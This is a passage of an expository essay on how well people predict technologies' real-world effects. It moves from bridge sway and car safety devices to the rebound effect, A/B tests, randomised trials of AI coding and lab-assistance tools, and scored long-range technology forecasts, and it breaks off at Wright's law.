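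Belykh, Bocian and colleagues argue in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (2021) that walking in step is a result of the bridge's swaying, not its cause. They know of at least 30 bridges that have swayed under pedestrians, and find little evidence that the people were in step. In the most definitive study, only about 20 per cent of the crowd walked in time with the bridge. When crowds crossed Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge in 2003, it swayed at two frequencies at once, and neither matched the average walking pace.

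Their alternative doesn't require walkers to coordinate. If two people walk side by side as mirror images, their sideways pushes on a still deck cancel. If the deck shifts left while their feet are planted, one person's leg leans further from the vertical and pushes harder, while the other's becomes more upright and pushes less. This leaves a net push in the direction the deck is moving. In an earlier model, from *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians*, walkers could also add to the sway without changing their pace.

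Belykh and colleagues simulated crowds on the bridge using three models of walking. In all three, the sway began to grow at about the predicted number of walkers, although in one model people could not fall into step. In the model where walkers synchronised most readily, they fell into step only when the bridge was already moving.

This is good evidence that people don't need to be in step to start the sway. It is less clear how much falling into step adds later. The simulations also depend on how people place their feet to keep their balance, and Belykh and colleagues acknowledge that experiments have not settled this. Walkers add to the sway under one plausible rule for foot placement and reduce it under another.

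Designers can use Arup's formula without resolving the dispute, because it relies on the measured average push, whatever its cause. But the cause matters if they try to avoid the problem by keeping the bridge's frequency away from the usual walking pace. This should work if the problem arises only when people walk in step, but Belykh and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous if the problem can arise without that.

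Arup could have learned of the danger in advance. In 1972, German engineers described a footbridge that swayed under a crowd. Somebody filmed the Auckland Harbour Bridge doing the same in 1975, and a Japanese study appeared in 1993. But none of this had reached the design codes, and Arup says nobody had measured the force that crowds exerted.

### Antilock brakes and stability control

The walkers in London changed their behaviour within seconds, and anyone could see the result. When drivers change how they drive because a car feels safer, the change is harder to detect. This behavioural adaptation can alter a design's effect even when the device works exactly as its makers predicted.

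Antilock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. On test tracks they also shortened stopping distances on most surfaces, though not on loose gravel. Many people expected them to prevent a lot of crashes.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) studied a Munich taxi company whose cars were the same except that some had antilock brakes and others had ordinary brakes. Over three years the taxis had 747 accidents, and those with antilock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference could easily have been chance. The researchers fitted some cars with hidden instruments and found that extremely hard braking was more common with antilock brakes. They also sent observers to ride as ordinary passengers, without telling them which brakes a car had. In the observers' records, drivers with antilock brakes took corners more sharply, kept to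 their lanes less accurately and caused more conflicts with other traffic.

The drivers probably adapted, but the accident figures can't show that this cancelled the whole benefit. If the 747 accidents divided about evenly between two groups that drove the same distance, chance alone could make the accident rates differ by roughly 15 per cent either way, so a real reduction of 5 or 10 per cent could have gone unnoticed. Taxi drivers in one city may also behave differently from other motorists.

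The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had data on far more crashes. In 1994, its statistician Charles Kahane found that antilock brakes reduced cars' involvement in fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads by 24 per cent, but fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road increased by 28 per cent. In 2009, with many more years of data, Kahane and Jennifer Dang found that antilock brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes but reduced crashes overall by 6 per cent for cars and 8 per cent for light trucks and vans.

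Antilock brakes did some good, but much less than people had hoped. Riskier driving may explain the extra run-off-road crashes. Another possible reason is that antilock brakes let drivers steer while braking hard. A car with locked wheels slides more or less straight ahead however far the driver turns the steering wheel, but with antilock brakes, a driver who panics and swerves may leave the road at speed. In that case, drivers reacted as they always had, and the brakes made that reaction more dangerous. The statistics are consistent with either explanation.

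Electronic stability control did much better. It detects when a car is starting to skid away from the direction the driver is steering and brakes individual wheels to bring it back. Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared car models before and after manufacturers made it standard. In 2004 he estimated that it cut the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by 56 per cent, and in 2010, with more data, he revised the estimate to 49 per cent. A 2011 evaluation for NHTSA found that it reduced involvement in fatal crashes of every kind by 23 per cent for cars and 20 per cent for light trucks and vans.

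These were not randomised trials, and a newer version of a model may have other improvements. Still, such a large effect on the crashes the system was meant to prevent is hard to attribute entirely to other causes. Any riskier driving the system encouraged must have had a much smaller effect.

James Hedlund, a road-safety researcher, suggested in 2000 that people compensate for a safety measure only if they notice it, it affects them, they have something to gain by behaving differently, and they are free to do so. Drivers can feel antilock brakes working whenever they brake hard on a wet road, but most seldom or never feel stability control intervene, so they have little chance to learn to rely on it. Drivers may therefore adapt more to antilock brakes, which would explain the two results. But researchers would need to use Hedlund's conditions to predict results for many other devices correctly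 before anyone could rely on the conditions. Stability control also had more deaths to prevent, because it acts on skids, which lead to many fatal crashes.

Antilock brakes were disappointing, but they helped make stability control possible, which was successful. Stability control uses the antilock system to brake individual wheels. An evaluation of antilock brakes alone leaves out this benefit.

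### The rebound effect

People also use a product more when it becomes cheaper to run, just as drivers travel further in cars that burn less fuel. Economists call this the rebound effect, and express it as the share of the expected energy saving that disappears:

actual saving = expected saving × (1 − rebound)

If an engineer predicts a 30 per cent saving and the rebound is 20 per cent, the actual saving is 30 × 0.8 = 24 per cent. With a car that burns 30 per cent less fuel per mile, this would happen if the owner drove about 8.6 per cent further, since 0.70 × 1.086 ≈ 0.76.

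The engineer's prediction about the car is still correct. The error comes from assuming that the owner will drive the same distance as before. The owner presumably gets something out of the extra driving. Similarly, a family that insulates a cold house and then keeps it warmer takes part of the benefit as comfort.

Steve Sorrell's 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre put the direct rebound, meaning extra use of the same product or service, at 10 to 30 per cent for both driving and home heating in rich countries. It can change as people grow richer. Small and Van Dender (2007) estimated a long-run rebound for American drivers of about 22 per cent for 1966 to 2001, but only about 11 per cent at the incomes and fuel prices of the last five of those years. Fuel had become a smaller share of the cost of driving, so cheaper travel per mile had less effect on how much people drove.

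Economists disagree much more about the total rebound. A household that saves money on petrol may spend it on a flight, and if many people buy less fuel, its price falls and others buy more. Gillingham and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2013 that the rebound effect was "overplayed" and that, even with these wider effects, it was unlikely to exceed 60 per cent. Brockway and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies of whole economies and concluded that rebound may remove more than half of the expected savings. These positions overlap, but a policy that keeps 70 per cent of its expected savings is very different from one that keeps 40 per cent.

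In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons claimed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, which would be a rebound of more than 100 per cent. That is plausible when greater efficiency opens up entirely new uses for a technology, but it is hard to test. Nobody can observe a Britain whose engines stayed inefficient, so estimates for a whole economy rely on models, and their results depend largely on their assumptions. The direct rebound effect is easier to measure because researchers can compare households or drivers with one another.

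Energy savings can fall short of predictions for reasons other than rebound, in which people use an appliance more because it is more efficient. Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2014) examined a Mexican programme that helped households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners. The new refrigerators cut household electricity use by about 8 per cent, a quarter of the predicted saving, while the new air conditioners increased it. People probably ran the air conditioners more, but some of the new refrigerators were also larger and had more features, and some of the old ones had been in better condition than the planners assumed.

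Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) found that the engineering model for a home-insulation programme in Michigan had predicted more than three times the savings that households achieved. They measured indoor temperatures to check for rebound and found no sign that the insulated homes were significantly warmer, so the model was probably wrong about the houses themselves. An engineer who blamed the whole shortfall on the residents' behaviour would have had no reason to correct the model.

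### Uses the inventor did not expect

People sometimes find a use for an invention that is entirely different from the one its inventor intended. *Inventing the Future*, a University of Houston radio talk by the engineer John Lienhard, gives several examples. Thomas Edison thought his phonograph would record the last words of the dying, James Watt said nobody should use his engines for transport, and the developers of radio wanted to replace the telegraph. Lienhard concludes that inventors and consumers design the future together. Ihde's case against the designer fallacy is based on similar examples.

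The phonograph is a weaker example of failed prediction than it seems, because Edison did list music among its uses. His article in the *North American Review* in 1878, a few months after he built the first machine, named about ten. Dictating letters came first, followed by talking books for the blind, the teaching of elocution, music, and a family record that would include the last words of the dying. He also proposed toys, talking clocks, the preservation of languages, and a connection to the telephone that would record calls.

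Edison foresaw that the phonograph would play music, the use that made it famous, as well as several other uses that became common much later, but he misjudged their relative importance. He marketed the machine to offices for dictation, with limited success. In 1889 a San Francisco businessman put coin-operated phonographs in a saloon, where customers paid to hear music, and the idea soon spread.

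A long list of possible uses is very likely to include the one that succeeds, so Edison deserves only modest credit for including music among his ten uses for the phonograph. An investor in 1878 needed to know which use would make money, and the list would have pointed to the wrong one. To do better, Edison would have had to predict what people would spend money on, which a cheap trial in a saloon later showed.

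Stories like these also tend to become simpler as people retell them. Lienhard says the typewriter's inventor intended it for personal letters, while Ihde says the first typewriters were for people with poor sight. Several people invented typewriters, so each may be right about a different machine. But a writer who chooses which inventor counts can make almost any successful product look like a surprise.

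### Which cases people record

Failures and surprises attract investigators and writers, while products that do what everyone expected mostly don't. Suppose engineers produce 1,000 designs and 20 of them behave in a seriously unexpected way. If writers cover 80 per cent of the surprising designs and 1 per cent of the others, they will publish 16 accounts of surprises and about 10 of ordinary success. Surprises would then make up about 60 per cent of the published cases, although only 2 per cent of the designs were surprising.

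Surprises that do little harm can go unrecorded too. Low and Burnton say that publicity about the Millennium Bridge "jogged memories" and brought earlier cases of swaying bridges to light. Before June 2000, an engineer who searched the literature would have thought the problem rarer than it was. Even now, a designer can't use Belykh and colleagues' list of at least 30 bridges to estimate how likely a new footbridge is to sway, because nobody has counted the bridges that carried similar crowds without swaying.

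Investigators have also tended to focus on the part that failed. The Comet inquiry established a great deal about the corners of the aircraft's windows, but hardly anyone has studied the thousands of correct predictions made about it. The engines, for example, worked normally until the cabin burst.

Crash statistics are much less selective. NHTSA's evaluations used records of cars with and without each device, whether or not anything surprising had happened, so they could show that one device helped a lot and the other only a little. These records exist because governments require the police to report crashes and manufacturers to identify their vehicles. Nobody collects similar records for most products, so a designer who wants to know how people use them has to arrange a study.

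## Randomised trials of what new tools do for their users

In a randomised trial, people are assigned at random to get the new tool or not, so statisticians can calculate how large a difference between the two groups is likely to arise by chance alone. A much larger difference is probably due to the tool.

If people write down their forecasts before the results exist, the trial also measures how well they foresaw the tool's effect. "Programmers who have this tool will finish a fifth sooner" is a conditional prediction about use, and researchers can compare it with what happened:

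forecast error = forecast effect − measured effect

The measured effect has sampling error, so a small gap between it and the forecast may not mean the forecast was wrong. But as in a blind prediction, forecasters can't adjust their answers after seeing the result, and an unsurprising result counts as much as a surprising one.

### Online A/B tests

Companies with large websites constantly run randomised trials called A/B tests. They show each visitor either the old version of a page or a new one, chosen at random, then compare a metric such as clicks or sales per visitor. *Introduction and Motivation* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), the first chapter of a textbook on these tests, reports that firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run thousands to tens of thousands of them every year, sometimes with millions of users.

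The tests don't usually come with numerical forecasts, but a team that builds a feature is normally betting that it will improve the metric, and most of these bets fail. According to Dmitriev (2016), about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric, a third made no detectable difference and a third made it worse. Microsoft's search engine, Bing (2013), reported an even lower success rate. Ron Kohavi, who used to lead Microsoft's experimentation team, has collected success rates from several companies. The table gives those in Kohavi (2022), along with the share of apparent successes that are probably due to luck.

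| Company | Ideas that succeed | Apparent successes due to luck |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb Search | 8% | about 26% |

(The last percentage comes from applying the same calculation to Airbnb's success rate.)

To see where the right-hand column comes from, suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 150 truly help. Its tests have 80 per cent power, which means that they detect a real improvement 80 per cent of the time, so 120 of the 150 register as wins. The usual threshold for statistical significance also lets 2.5 per cent of useless ideas pass as wins, which adds about 21 of the other 850. The company therefore declares 141 wins, of which 120, or 85 per cent, are real. If s is the share of ideas that truly help, then

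share of wins that are false = 0.025(1 − s) / [0.025(1 − s) + 0.8s]

The fewer ideas that work, the more likely it is that a win in an A/B test is a false positive. People often miss this, and *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) sets out to correct misunderstandings of these tests. Kohavi complains that some companies selling testing software label one minus the p-value "confidence", which customers can easily mistake for the chance that a win is real. Even real wins tend to look bigger than they are, because a lucky measurement helps an idea pass the test (the optimizer's curse).

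Among the changes at Microsoft that made a detectable difference, teams got the direction right only about half the time, as they would have done by tossing a coin. They may still have some skill, because most random changes to a page that people have spent years improving would presumably make it worse. Bing similarly attributes its own low success rate to its pages already being highly optimised.

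A low success rate can also make business sense, because testing a small change is cheap and a team may sensibly try an idea that it expects to fail. One change to Bing increased revenue by 12 per cent, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, which could have paid for a great many failed tests. Nobody had appreciated the change's value before the test, so forecasts can also be wrong by underestimating an idea. Success rates leave out good ideas that a company underrated so badly that it never tried them.

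The published figures cover only ideas that suit an A/B test, as Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021) points out. A company can test the colour of a button this way, but not the purchase of a competitor, because it can't randomly choose which customers the purchase affects. A success rate also doesn't measure how far people's forecasts were from the actual results. To measure that, researchers have to ask people for numerical forecasts before the test.

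### AI tools and experienced programmers

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, asked for numerical predictions in a trial it ran between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source software projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had over a million lines of code.

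Each programmer listed real tasks that the project needed and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Fixing the tasks before the coin toss mattered because AI might otherwise have appeared to help just by encouraging people to split their work into more pieces.

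The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. METR also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning for forecasts, and offered to pay them more for accurate ones. The economics experts expected a cut of 39 per cent, and the machine learning experts 38 per cent. The tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent.

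On a task that needed an hour without AI, the programmers would have expected to take about 46 minutes with AI, but would have taken about 71. Afterwards, they would have believed that the task needed 89 minutes without AI.

Because only 16 programmers took part, the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent, so the true effect may have been close to zero. But the forecast saving of 24 per cent is far outside the interval, so the forecasts were wrong even if AI made almost no difference.

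The programmers predicted how long tasks would take moderately well. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. They had spent years learning how long such tasks take, but nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so they had much less opportunity to learn how AI affected their speed.

The slowdown is odd, because the programmers were free to ignore AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help. If they had judged this correctly and cared only about speed, being allowed to use AI could not have slowed them down. They may have misjudged it, which would fit their mistaken forecasts. Some said AI made the work less tiring, so they may have been content to take longer. Others said they used it more than usual because they were in an experiment.

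Screen recordings show that, with AI allowed, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for its answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the programmers' familiarity with their projects and the size of the projects. They warn against assuming that AI would slow down people working on small or unfamiliar projects.

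The result is also out of date. METR (2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. AI seemed to save the returning programmers 18 per cent of their time (confidence interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more) and the new recruits 4 per cent (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

METR doesn't trust these estimates and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had left some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

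Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change its result. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI would save 5 per cent of the time on eight of them and 80 per cent on the other two. AI would save 20 of the 100 hours. If the programmer holds back the two tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of only 5 per cent.

The trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some volunteers. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR believes AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

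The forecasters of early 2025 were therefore wrong about the tools available then, but a 24 per cent saving may have been a fair estimate for tools that arrived within a year. When a technology changes this quickly, researchers have to record which version a forecast was about in order to score it.

### AI help for laboratory novices

By early 2025 AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own fields. These results raised the worry that AI could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helped beginners with safe versions of the kind of laboratory work this would require.

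The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Nobody taught the participants how to do the experiments. The main outcome was how many completed three core tasks, which involved growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

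Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict these rates before the results were in. The forecasters were 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts).

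| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Measured | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate and the virologists' were the least. Perhaps virologists have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and there was only one trial. Its result was low, which favoured anyone who tends to give low estimates. Parry and colleagues rightly decline to conclude that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject.

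How wrong the forecasters were about AI depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. They expected AI to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, from 12% to 27%. The measured rate was about one point lower with AI, with a sampling error of roughly 7 or 8 points either way, so the trial rules out a gain of 15 points. But the forecasts also imply that AI would multiply the chance of success by 2.25, and the trial doesn't rule that out, because so few participants succeeded that the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

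Anyone who plans a trial has to predict roughly how it will turn out, and the organisers of this one also overestimated the beginners. They chose the number of participants on the assumption that far more people would succeed. Because success was so rare, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The results for individual tasks and steps were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, their best estimate is that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range is 0.74 to 2.62. They chose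 this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

Excellent test scores translated into so little because experts write the tests in technical language and can spot a bad answer, while a beginner may not know what to ask or when the model is wrong. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences wrong. Participants with access to AI ordered materials sooner but didn't choose the right ones more often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the terms used for the steam engine, the tests measured the models' function, but the forecasters had to predict their use.

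Unlike METR's programmers, the beginners who had AI grew more sceptical of it with experience, and thought it helped them less in the eighth week than in the second. Over the same period, the beginners without AI came to think it would have helped them more. Those with AI may have become more sceptical because dead cells are easier to notice than a programming task that takes longer than it should.

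The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants spent most of their time with models available in June 2025. GPT-5 arrived six weeks into the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an amateur outside the trial would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that AI could do. After learning the result, the median forecaster expected a 7 per cent success rate with AI if somebody repeated the trial in 2026. That forecast could prove too low, the opposite of the forecasters' earlier mistake.

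### From more code to finished software

Trials like METR's measure how long a task takes, but a company buying AI tools wants to know whether it will get more finished software. Two studies from 2026 address that question over longer periods, but neither is randomised, so the people who adopted AI may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. People who had adopted every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, saved 180 per cent more batches of changes to their code. But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases, which are packaged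 versions that other people can install.

The researchers attribute this to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and they estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two have equal weight, which keeps the arithmetic simple, the formula is

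output = (0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code, H is the human effort spent on it afterwards, and both equal 1 before AI. Doubling the code without any more human effort raises output by 21 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. Somebody who knew exactly how much faster AI writes code, but overlooked the reviewers, would predict far too much software.

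Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps have appeared since the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The marketplaces also don't include software that companies write for themselves.

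*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within twelve months by using AI. Output meant the number of pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, that each engineer got accepted. By April 2026 the number of pull requests per active engineer was 2.09 times what it had been before the announcement.

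Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each engineer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among co-workers whose use of AI stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The engineers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, then kept growing as they used it more. Estimates of the average gain from adoption range from 14 to 42 per cent, depending on the method of calculation.

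The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that the engineers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was 44 per cent in newer parts of the company's code, but only 12 per cent in parts that dated from before 2022, where it could have been due to chance. The smaller gain in older code fits the slowdown METR found on old and complicated projects.

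All this code had to be checked, and the company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and automated reviewers took over much of the work. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, but He and colleagues caution that this measure would miss slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

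They regard their estimate as an upper bound for the industry, because this company was keen on AI and paid for as much of it as its engineers wanted. Their findings and those of METR's first trial could both be right, because the two studies tested different tools on different kinds of code, with engineers who had had very different amounts of practice.

### What trials miss

Trials often end before people have finished adapting. METR's first trial found no clear sign of improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor, whereas the company's engineers reached their largest gains after about nine months. The engineers may have needed those months to learn to use AI well, but the models also improved during that time, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. When they tested for a jump in output after an imaginary model release in August 2025, they found one as large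 as those after the real releases.

Comparing users with non-users can also hide how the users affect everyone else. Suppose five people in a team of ten, chosen at random, get an AI tool that saves each of them three hours a week, but everyone on the team spends an extra hour a week reviewing the additional code. The users gain two hours and the others lose one, so the trial would measure a benefit of three hours per user. A manager who multiplied this by five would expect the team to save 15 hours a week, but it saves only five. If everyone then gets the tool and the reviewing doubles, each person gains one hour instead of three.

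Researchers can avoid some of this by randomising whole teams instead of individuals, but they then need many more people. No practical trial could randomise whole societies to measure a tool's effects on them. When the forecasters learned how little AI had helped the laboratory novices, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The trial had tested one step towards such an outbreak, and the forecasters still had to guess about the other steps.

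Tools can also change faster than researchers can test them. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial had taken four people more than a year to set up and cost $1.9 million, while AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are still a good guide. Companies would release models based on the quick tests, then tighten the safeguards if a trial later found a problem. He admits that this works only if the company can still change the model's safeguards, which it can't do once other people have downloaded the model and run their own copies.

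## Scored records of long-range technology forecasts

Since no trial can measure a technology's effects on a whole society, researchers collect old forecasts and check which came true. Few of these are conditional predictions like a designer's. A forecast that robots will clean most homes by 2000 depends on wages, rival products and what people want, as well as on what robots can do, so it is closer to the prophecy that Popper distrusted.

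### How researchers score old forecasts

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true. If the forecaster gave probabilities, researchers can use the Brier score instead:

Brier score = the average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

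Most old forecasts came without probabilities, and their hit rates can easily mislead, partly because the forecasts were vaguely worded. Many people forecast that computers would transform education, for example, and whether they were right depends on how strict the judge is. Forecasters who judge themselves have a motive to be generous. On the blog Andy Hinesight, a professional futurist reports that he and his colleagues were about 67 per cent accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent. The blogger was dismayed to find that a panel of eight reviewers had given a famous list of forecasts a much lower score.

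People also remember good forecasts and forget bad ones. In 2014 newspapers praised the novelist Isaac Asimov for a 1964 description of 2014 that proved accurate. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, call this praise anecdotal and know of no count of his hits and misses. Suppose 200 writers each make ten forecasts, and each forecast has a 30 per cent chance of coming true. About two of the writers will get at least seven right by luck, and journalists looking back fifty years later will write about those two.

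Even an honest hit rate means little without a base rate, the score that somebody with no special insight would have got. One way to allow for it is

skill = (hit rate − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

A forecaster who is right 76 per cent of the time has a skill of 0.4 if a naive guesser would have been right 60 per cent of the time, and zero if the guesser would also have been right 76 per cent of the time. Most studies don't report this base rate. A study of mental health care described by Kott and Perconti is a partial exception. In 1981 its forecasters predicted that nine developments would happen within thirty years and that nine others would not, and 13 of the 18 predictions were correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5 per cent of the time.

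Hit rates also leave out inventions that nobody forecast. If 60 forecasts on a list come true but 200 important inventions appear, the list omitted at least 140 of them, however high its hit rate.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a famous list of a hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of eight judge these forecasts, and it rated fewer than half as good and timely.

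Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident, since anyone who calls a hundred events very likely presumably expects at least 80 of them to happen. They did much better in computers and communications, where about 80 per cent of their forecasts were right, while no other field reached much more than 50 per cent. Albright attributes this to computing's rising capabilities and falling costs, which were already steady trends in 1967 and continued.

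The economist John Kay (1998) writes in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone who in 1966 projected the then-recent pace of change in transport, drugs and materials would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. He adds that the automated department stores forecast at the time were technically feasible, but people didn't want them.

Forecasters have also underestimated some very successful products. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies technology bubbles, agrees in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that most technology forecasts are too optimistic, but gives computers and mobile phones as exceptions. In the early 1980s, consultants reportedly told the telephone company AT&T to expect about 900,000 American mobile subscribers in 2000, but there were more than 100 million.

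In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) examined predictions that Americans made in those years and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts did no better in their own fields than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, as one would expect if effects depend on more things that the forecaster doesn't know.

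### Why two studies got 14 per cent and 76 per cent

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts. They found that only the method and the number of years ahead being forecast significantly affected accuracy. Forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 or 39 per cent of the time, and those for longer periods only 14 per cent. Quantitative methods were best for predicting when something would happen, while expert panels had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

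Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory found much higher accuracy at longer horizons. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in or around 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true) to 1 (entirely true), and the average rating was 0.76.

The two studies differ mainly in what they counted as a success. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted year, early or late by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as a success if, by 2020, anyone in the world had built and fully tested the technology, put it on sale or tried it out in the field. Suppose someone forecast in 1995 that armies would have robot scouts in 2020, and the first one passed its tests in 2005. Kott and Perconti would have given the forecast full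 marks. Fye and colleagues would have failed it, because the robot appeared more than seven and a half years before 2020.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Overall | Computing and information | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | a panel called it good and timely | under 50% | about 80% | under about 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | dated technology events | happened within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond | more accurate | less accurate |
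| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for about 2020 | available somewhere by 2020 | 76% | 87% | 65% |

The 76 per cent figure is more relevant to a designer deciding whether something is possible, but the 14 per cent figure should concern an investor deciding when to build a factory.

Kott and Perconti's figure is probably somewhat generous. If only forecasts rated above one half count as successes, 59 of the 81 succeeded, or 73 per cent. They also mention an accuracy of 89 per cent, the share of forecasts that pointed to areas where research had advanced and was still active. That test is very easy to pass because large fields of military research seldom close. Some of the forecasts were also safe when they were made. One was that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, but the American V-22 tiltrotor had first flown in 1989. The scoring was, however, hard on cautious forecasters.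 Kott and Perconti removed phrases such as "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made", so a forecaster who thought something had a 60 per cent chance lost as much for a miss as one who was certain.

All three studies found that forecasts about computing and information did best. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about sensors scored 0.95 on average, while those about weapons aimed at visible targets scored 0.50. They call the reasons "far from obvious". The steady trends Albright describes are a plausible explanation, but a field can also score well because its products are easier to demonstrate.

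Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says these three studies share many limitations. It says experiments that collect precise forecasts now and score them later would be better, but each would take at least ten years.

### Wright's law

Forecasts of cost are easier to score, because a price is a number that somebody recorded. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by about the same share each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law can be written as

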